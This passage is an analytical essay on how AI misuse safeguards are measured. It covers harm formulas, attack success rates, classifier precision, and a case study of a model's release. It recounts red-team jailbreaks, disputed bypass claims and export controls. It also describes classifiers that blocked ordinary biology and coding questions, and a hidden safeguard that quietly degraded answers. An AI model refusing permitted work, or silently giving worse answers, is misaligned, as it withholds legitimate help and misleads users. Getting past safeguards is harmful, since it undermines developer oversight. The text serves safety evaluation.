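Defence A is better below this value and Defence B is better above it. For insults, *S* may be close to 1, because an insult hurts about as much however the user obtained it. For help with a biological weapon, *S* could be in the millions.

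The number of determined attackers matters just as much. If one appears every 30 days instead of every day, *S* has to be 30 times as large, or about 318, for Defence B to be the better choice.

Rankings of real models can reverse too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from sending 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. With few answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B. The order changed after about 1,000 answers per request. After 10,000, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. However, an automated judge graded the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if every answer were harmless,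 so different judge errors on the two models could explain the reversal.

### The terms each measure leaves out

The calculation for the two defences extends to any number of kinds of misuse:

expected harm = Σ (attempts × success probability × severity)

The sum covers every kind of misuse, from casual requests for insults to determined attempts to build a weapon. Prevalence reflects the number of attempts and their probability of success, but not their severity. An attack success rate measures only the probability of success, and only for the attacks tested.

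Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use. They took failure rates from a 2024 benchmark and request rates from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures for two of the models:

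| | Requests per 1,000 queries | Claude 3 Opus failures | Llama 3 8B failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.3 | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 7.9 | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Hate | 1.4 | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Self-harm | 0.5 | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Simple average | – | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Expected failures per 1,000 queries | – | 20.0 | 13.7 |

Claude 3 Opus did better than Llama 3 8B in three of the four categories and on the simple average, but it would produce more failures in use because it did worse in the most common category. Yu and colleagues write that their weighting preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, where it multiplies every model's rate by the same number, but not for the total. The totals are rough because models may fail much less often on real requests than on benchmark requests. They also leave out severity, so they don't show that Llama 3 8B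 was safer.

The number of users can matter more than the failure rate. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts, but they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The difference in estimated harm would matter to a regulator deciding where to intervene first, while a parent choosing a chatbot for one child would care more that the failure rates were the same.

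Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split the formula further in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Their organisation, SaferAI, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and found that no single factor explained most of the risk that AI added. This suggests that a measure of any one factor could miss much of the added risk. But many of the inputs were expert guesses, and SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

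### Why averages mislead under attack

Prevalence depends on which requests people happened to send, but attackers look for requests that work. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to get past any safeguards. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia about once in eight million tries, but to the most effective rewording of it in 28% of tries. A sample of ordinary traffic might never include that rewording, but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly.

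Attackers can also share what they find. Suppose the determined attacker publishes a jailbreak for Defence A that works for everyone who copies it. If *k* of the 100 casual users copy it, the expected number of failures per day is:

0.9 + *k* + 0.01 × (100 − *k*) = 1.9 + 0.99*k*

With nine copiers this comes to 10.8, so prevalence is now higher under Defence A than under Defence B. The developer could not have foreseen this from the previous month's prevalence. The same could happen to Defence B, but an attacker would need 20 days on average to succeed, which gives the developer more time to find and fix the weakness before then.

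The danger of a shared jailbreak depends on how quickly people can use it to do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all of an AI assistant's safeguards useless. With the paper's illustrative settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices needed a long time to carry out an attack. A developer who could respond within a month would have been fast enough, but a month would be too slow if an attack took only a few days.

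A few events may cause most of the harm. Copyright damages show how uneven losses can be. Yu and colleagues cite 202 awards by US courts, with a typical value of about $31,600 and a spread from roughly $345 to $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with that spread, the largest 5% account for nearly three-quarters of the money, and the average is about 13 times the typical award. A company that had paid only a few awards would probably underestimate its average loss. Similarly, a month of minor chatbot failures is weak evidence about average harm if most of the harm comes from one disaster every ten years.

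### Why worst-case results mislead

A worst-case test provides its own attacker, so the result doesn't depend on how many capable attackers exist. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that defending against every possible attack makes sense in high-assurance settings but is entirely inappropriate for the financially motivated crime that most internet users face. Such criminals have to make a profit on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example that guessing a bank password from the name of someone's dog occasionally works, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the criminal could steal.

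In software security, the gap between possible and actual attacks can be large. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck, counted 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The true share may be higher, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public. Even a small share can do a lot of damage if the exploited flaws are in widely used software.

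These economic arguments are weaker for AI misuse when the attacker doesn't need to make a profit, as with a terrorist, or when the attack is easy to copy. A universal jailbreak may take an expert 50 hours to find but almost no effort to copy. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that require effort for each victim from scalable ones, which take about the same effort regardless of the number of victims. A published jailbreak is similar to a scalable attack because it only has to be found once, however many people use it.

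An ASR also leaves out what attackers could do without the model. If they could get equally useful instructions from a library, even an ASR of 100% would add no risk. Clymer and colleagues therefore subtract the risk that would exist without the AI assistant:

added risk = attempts × damage per success × (success probability with the assistant − success probability without it)

Suppose people make 20 serious attempts at some attack each year. They succeed 2% of the time without AI, 6% with an unguarded assistant and 3% with a guarded one. The unguarded assistant therefore adds an expected 0.8 successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.2. The safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk, even though every attacker may have jailbroken the assistant at some point.

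Safeguards can reduce risk by slowing attackers down. If someone would need 100 hours to reach a given chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours, they need 140 hours in total, and some will give up before then. The benefit depends on how long attackers are willing to persist, which experts have to estimate.

Even the baseline risk is hard to establish, and AI does not always increase it. In SaferAI's models, the AI systems of 2025 increased risk in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios, but not in the other two.

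A test of one safeguard can also exaggerate the danger if others would catch the attacker later. Suppose an attacker needs 30 harmful answers, and each carries an independent 5% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has only a 21% chance (0.95^30) of getting all 30 on one account. Bans help only if opening another account is difficult, which Clymer and colleagues suggest testing separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would have lost to each ban. They warn that evaluations risk "crying wolf" if developers instead make every assumption as pessimistic as possible.

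### Which improvements does each measure encourage?

Schultz introduced Facebook's metrics with the motto "what you measure, you can improve". A team trying to lower prevalence will usually work on common failures, for example by covering more languages and kinds of violation or by training its classifiers on better-labelled data. To lower worst-case ASR, a team will instead look for universal jailbreaks and close them, even if hardly anyone uses them.

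Either team may choose the less useful project. The table returns to the two invented defences, with *S* set at 100, and compares halving the share of casual attempts missed with halving the determined attacker's success rate:

| | Failures per day | Worst-case ASR | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1.9 | 90% | 91 |
| A, with casual misses halved | 1.4 | 90% | 90.5 |
| A, with attacker's success halved | 1.45 | 45% | 46 |
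| Defence B | 10.05 | 5% | 15 |
| B, with casual misses halved | 5.05 | 5% | 10 |
| B, with attacker's success halved | 10.025 | 2.5% | 12.5 |

A team that uses Defence A and is judged by prevalence will prefer to halve casual misses, which barely reduces harm. A team that uses Defence B and is judged by worst-case ASR will concentrate on the determined attacker, although halving casual misses would prevent twice as much harm. So even when a determined success is 100 times as harmful as a casual one, reducing ordinary misuse may be the best use of effort if the safeguard already stops nearly all determined attackers.

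### Forecasting rare failures

A random sample rarely contains the worst failures, so some researchers use a small sample to forecast the worst failures in a much larger one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query in a sample produces a harmful answer, even if the model refuses it on most tries. It then uses the riskiest queries in the sample to predict how risky the worst query in a larger set will be.

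Write the probability for the worst query as 10^−*m*. Their method assumes that *m* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer (*m* = 6), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (*m* = 4). Each tenfold increase then multiplies *m* by two-thirds:

| Queries | *m* | Chance of harm from the worst query |
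|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. They tested this method on automatically generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all such tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample.

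A factor of ten is a large error for a release decision, but a forecast that far off is still more informative than a test that found no failures. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries, and was correct 75% of the time.

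The forecasts require estimates of very small probabilities, which normally take thousands of answers per query. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is on average 1/2,000 as likely to write them, the original's rate is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers in that many. Their method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

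Developers want to see examples of rare failures as well as estimate how common they are. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples efficiently. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has collected some real failures and then trains a copy to produce more like them. For very rare failures, collecting that first set could take a lot of sampling.

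None of these forecasts gives a true worst case. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble the ones they tested, and they checked forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times as large as the sample. An attacker who changes method in response to the safeguard violates that assumption. Searching directly for attacks doesn't require the assumption, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

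## What does a stricter safeguard cost ordinary users?

The comparison of Defences A and B counted only harmful requests. Safeguards also block harmless ones, and when misuse is very rare, most of the people blocked by even an accurate classifier have done nothing wrong.

### Precision when misuse is rare

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

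- harmful conversations flagged = 95% × 100 = 95
- harmless conversations flagged = 0.1% × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- precision = 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The classifier flags about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one. An earlier example had a false-positive rate ten times as high but a precision of 62%, because 2% of its conversations were harmful, compared with one in 100,000 here. For a base rate *b*, the general formula is:

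precision = recall × *b* ÷ (recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

Raising the classifier's recall would hardly improve its precision, which would be only 1% even if it caught all 100 harmful conversations. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 105,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take more than 300,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

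Whether this classifier is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A social media platform that banned every flagged account would punish more than 100 innocent people for each offender. By comparison, Meta puts its enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%. Having a person review every flag would be fairer but slow, taking about 500 hours at three minutes per flag.

A team trying to prevent mass-casualty attacks might accept the same classifier. If it only blocks answers, it interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000 and lets through five harmful conversations instead of 100. The team would still have to test it against adaptive attackers, because it may catch far fewer than 95% of their attempts.

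### Choosing a threshold

Many classifiers give each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also blocks more harmless ones. The table shows three invented settings for the same 10 million conversations:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision |
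|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 25 more harmful conversations and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 360 for each additional harmful conversation stopped. Moving from medium to low stops only four more and blocks another 90,000 harmless ones, or 22,500 for each. The low threshold therefore makes sense only if missing a harmful conversation is at least 22,500 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. This is plausible if the harmful conversation gives substantial help with a biological weapon, but hard to believe if it only produces an insult.

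A developer can avoid this trade-off only by improving the classifier. Better training data, for example, might raise recall and lower the false-positive rate at the same time.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model was much better than its predecessors at hacking and biological research. New classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which is using a model's answers to train a competing model. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal by default, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

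Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that its classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. With a wider margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. A wider margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only material inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any previous launch. After US export controls had taken the model offline, Anthropic added a classifier to block a reported bypass. This classifier flagged a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

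The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it worried that well-resourced attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

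Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. It estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The broad classifier left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they would have gone without the model either way, but a more precise classifier would have preserved most of the model's value in their field.

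Users soon found that harmless prompts triggered the safeguards. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that the classifier switched models at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" triggered it. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" caused a switch, although it got a normal answer within days. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Claburn that the safeguards were too strict.

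These complaints prove that the classifiers made obvious mistakes, but not how often. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, tried 120 questions from a public collection of multiple-choice exams, 15 in each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
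| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test's headline finding, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, is weak because a gap this large would appear about 10% of the time if both subjects had the same underlying rate. But the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's description of near-total blocking in biology.

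The test's overall rate of 36% is a poor measure of typical use, because half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, which most users ask about much less often. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, did not dwell on the restrictions and wrote that Fable 5 outperformed nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin" (Fortune, 2026).

### A hidden safeguard

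Anthropic's initial approach to people who might use Fable 5 to build rival frontier models was to make its answers less useful without telling them, rather than switch to a weaker model. Claburn reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic hid a safeguard as a way to reduce false positives. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests. But hiding the safeguard makes each false positive more harmful, because a user who doesn't know that the system has degraded an answer can't complain, rephrase the question or try another model. After two days of protest, Anthropic apologised and made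 the safeguard visible.

### 5% of sessions or 0.05% of queries?

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for classifiers on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the first counts sessions and the second counts queries.

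A session can contain many queries, and one flag is enough to count the whole session. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in a session of 20 queries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^20 ≈ 1%

The same classifier could therefore have a refusal rate of 0.05% per query or 1% per session. Sessions would need about 100 queries each for the per-session rate to reach 5%, so the choice of denominator probably explains only part of the difference between the two models. Fable 5's classifiers also covered many more subjects.

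Neither figure separates mistakes from correct blocks. Claburn wrote that it was unclear whether the false-positive rate was above or below 5%. Measured by session, the rate could not be much above 5%, because false flags can't outnumber all flags and nearly all sessions are presumably harmless. If harmful sessions are that rare, most of the flagged sessions were probably harmless too.

An average fallback rate also doesn't show which users are affected. If 4% of sessions concerned biology, and all of those sessions but no others triggered a fallback, the overall rate would be 4%, but a biologist would see a fallback in every session about their work.

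Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a block on content outside the range that a classifier is supposed to cover. Fable 5's biology classifier is supposed to cover dual-use research, which could help either a drug developer or an attacker, so a block on a legitimate virologist's question about such research counts as correct. Precision measured this way could be very high even if almost everyone blocked was innocent.

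### The August retuning

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then consulted internal and external experts and retrained the classifier. It expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and on questions from biology students.

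Anthropic's only statement about robustness was that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use biology research. It published no recall figure and no results from attackers who tried to get past the retuned version. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the burden on users fell, but weak evidence that protection stayed the same.

The 85% reduction in biology fallbacks doesn't show whether the updated classifier still catches as many dangerous requests, because it counts all fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, ten of them on dangerous requests. The 1,500 that remained after the update could include all ten dangerous requests or only five, and the reduction would be 85% either way.

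Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram shows the boundary moving closer to harmful content, which leaves a smaller safety margin. If the margin did shrink, a weak jailbreak that would previously have reached only harmless material might now reach something worse. New tests with adaptive attackers would be the best way to check this.

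A classifier update in September was harder to interpret because Anthropic may have counted false positives differently than it had in August. In its safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking. It also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. A better classifier could achieve both, but the report defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which may exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as part of the margin. The August announcement counted those requests as false positives.

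Professional biologists gained less from the August update than students and patients did, because Fable 5 continued to pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic addresses this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. The program could reduce false positives without loosening the rules for anonymous users, but researchers who can't or won't be verified would still face the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the model, released in November 2026, still routes many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

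### Reducing the cost with two stages

Classifiers also take computing power, which makes a model more expensive to run. A two-stage design can reduce both this cost and the number of refusals. A first classifier that uses little computing power checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second classifier, which determines whether to block them. The first classifier can wrongly flag many harmless conversations because a flag only leads to a second check.

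Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first stage flags 5% of harmless conversations and the second stage blocks 1% of those. The final false-positive rate is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. If the second stage adds 20% to the cost of each conversation it checks, running it on 5% of traffic adds 1% to the total cost.

However, recall falls because the second stage only checks conversations that the first stage flags. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful conversations and the second catches 97% of those, the system catches about 95%. The second stage may also perform worse than it does on ordinary traffic, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that look most suspicious.

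Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much this approach can save. After the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, Sharma and colleagues improved the training and used a smaller model for the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, this 2025 version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues report the later results:

| System | Refusals | Added computing cost |
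|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | 0.38% more conversations | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% of queries | about 36% |
| 2026 production version | 0.050% of queries | about 1% |

The exchange classifier needs 50% more computing power than the previous system. The 36% in the table assumes that the previous system added 23.7%. The production version uses this kind of classifier only as a second stage, after its probe has screened all traffic. The final decision combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. Anthropic found that each can detect things the other misses.

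The production version refuses slightly more queries than the exchange classifier alone, but it uses more than 95% less computation. On 10 million queries, it would refuse about 5,000 instead of 3,800.

Anthropic describes the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction in refusals. The real reduction may be smaller, and it is much less clear than the reduction in compute, because the older figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and the newer one from a month of individual queries. The older figure also reflects a net increase of only about 19 refused conversations.

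These rates were also low because the safeguards had a narrow target, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same general approach can still block a great deal of harmless work if a developer defines the forbidden area broadly, as happened with Fable 5.

### Distorted capability tests

Blocking also made it hard for outsiders to measure Fable 5's capabilities. Testers who sent it a difficult science question might get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 or no answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how several organisations dealt with this.

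Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and ranked second. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the system ranked 94th. The whole difference comes from refused questions that Opus answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. On Vals's overall index, which covers many subjects, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

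Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, included the fallback answers that Opus 4.8 gave to blocked questions. These made up about 8% of the answers in its index of ten tests, mostly on science questions, and the combined system ranked first. The score is a reasonable estimate of what users of Anthropic's apps would get, but it understates or overstates the underlying model's ability depending on how well Opus handled the blocked questions.

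Leaving out the blocked tasks can also skew a model's score, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than average. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, addressed this by comparing all models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed by itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. When the tasks that Opus had helped to answer were included, the scores were 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

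Testers could not easily tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so anyone who didn't check the log could credit Fable 5 with Opus's work.

The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests at all because it objected to another of the new safeguards, which required Anthropic to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days to help detect attacks and reduce false positives. The foundation did not want to hand over its private test questions. Business customers with confidential data faced the same choice.

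Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* warned that the public might not get the performance in Anthropic's published scores. A researcher studying how fast AI is advancing needs scores measured without the classifiers, while a hospital choosing a model needs scores measured with them. The hospital would also have to repeat its tests after each update, because a change like the one in August can greatly alter the answers it gets even if the underlying model stays the same.

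## Does one successful jailbreak show that a safeguard is inadequate?

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was far too minor to justify the restriction. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic or an expert it consulted, so the accounts of officials, Amazon and outside critics are an important check on it.

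### The Fable 5 export controls

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past those classifiers. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared its findings with administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks, but would not discuss the details.

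The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

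That evening, the government barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

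Anthropic then tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

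The 99% figure covers only one known technique, not an attacker who adapts. Better evidence comes from CAISI, which tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

### What got through and what lay behind the safeguards

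Officials and Anthropic disagreed partly because Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while officials were also worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

In Anthropic's test on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the government had reason to be concerned.

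Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing unusual out of Fable 5, but it is much weaker evidence about what else they could have got. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test can't distinguish a jailbreak that unlocks routine skills from one that unlocks everything. The researchers would have learned more by trying the same technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find.

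Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She considered their successful requests ordinary defensive work, since defenders need AI to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs. She helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, so her opinion carries weight, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They argued that other models had similar abilities, which many of them knew from their own work. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so their letter is weak evidence about the report's contents.

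Actual misuse would have strengthened the government's case. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

After the controls ended, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier obstructed routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had acknowledged this drawback. If the original jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the fix may have hindered defenders without weakening attackers much.

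### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI had already found arguably more serious weaknesses in Fable 5, and Anthropic published them on the day of the release. Within a few hours, AISI's testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row using software tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, but were working on changes that might let them do so.

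AISI warned that the time and effort involved were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. Its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks that involved using tools. This may have taken up some of the two days, which would make the safeguards look harder to break than they were. Because the testers had so little time, their failure to complete a long attack is also only weak evidence that such an attack was not feasible.

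*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites this test and AISI's six-hour universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 as evidence that jailbreaks had become easier to find. Ranking the models by these two times would be the kind of comparison AISI warned against.

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as breaking them. AISI got answers to single questions within hours, but had not reliably completed a long attack after more than two days.

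### When does a bypass count as a jailbreak?

In the week Fable 5 was released, an AI hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its restrictions and obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because Pliny had persuaded the model to continue despite its own refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general, already public information.

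Pliny counted it as a jailbreak whenever the model answered something it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic counted only attacks that got past the core safeguards and obtained meaningful help with a highly dangerous activity. Both definitions are useful, the first for testing refusal training and the second for testing the whole system. If Pliny's screenshots are genuine, they show that refusal training failed in those conversations, but not that the whole system would have given dangerous help, because the classifiers were still running.

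Later that month, Anthropic used a broader definition and divided jailbreaks into three types:

- A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only material inside the safety margin, which is probably harmless.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually considers its severity low to moderate.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

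Anthropic classified the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor. Under this definition, a jailbreak can be real even if the answer is harmless, which the spokesperson's earlier definition had ruled out.

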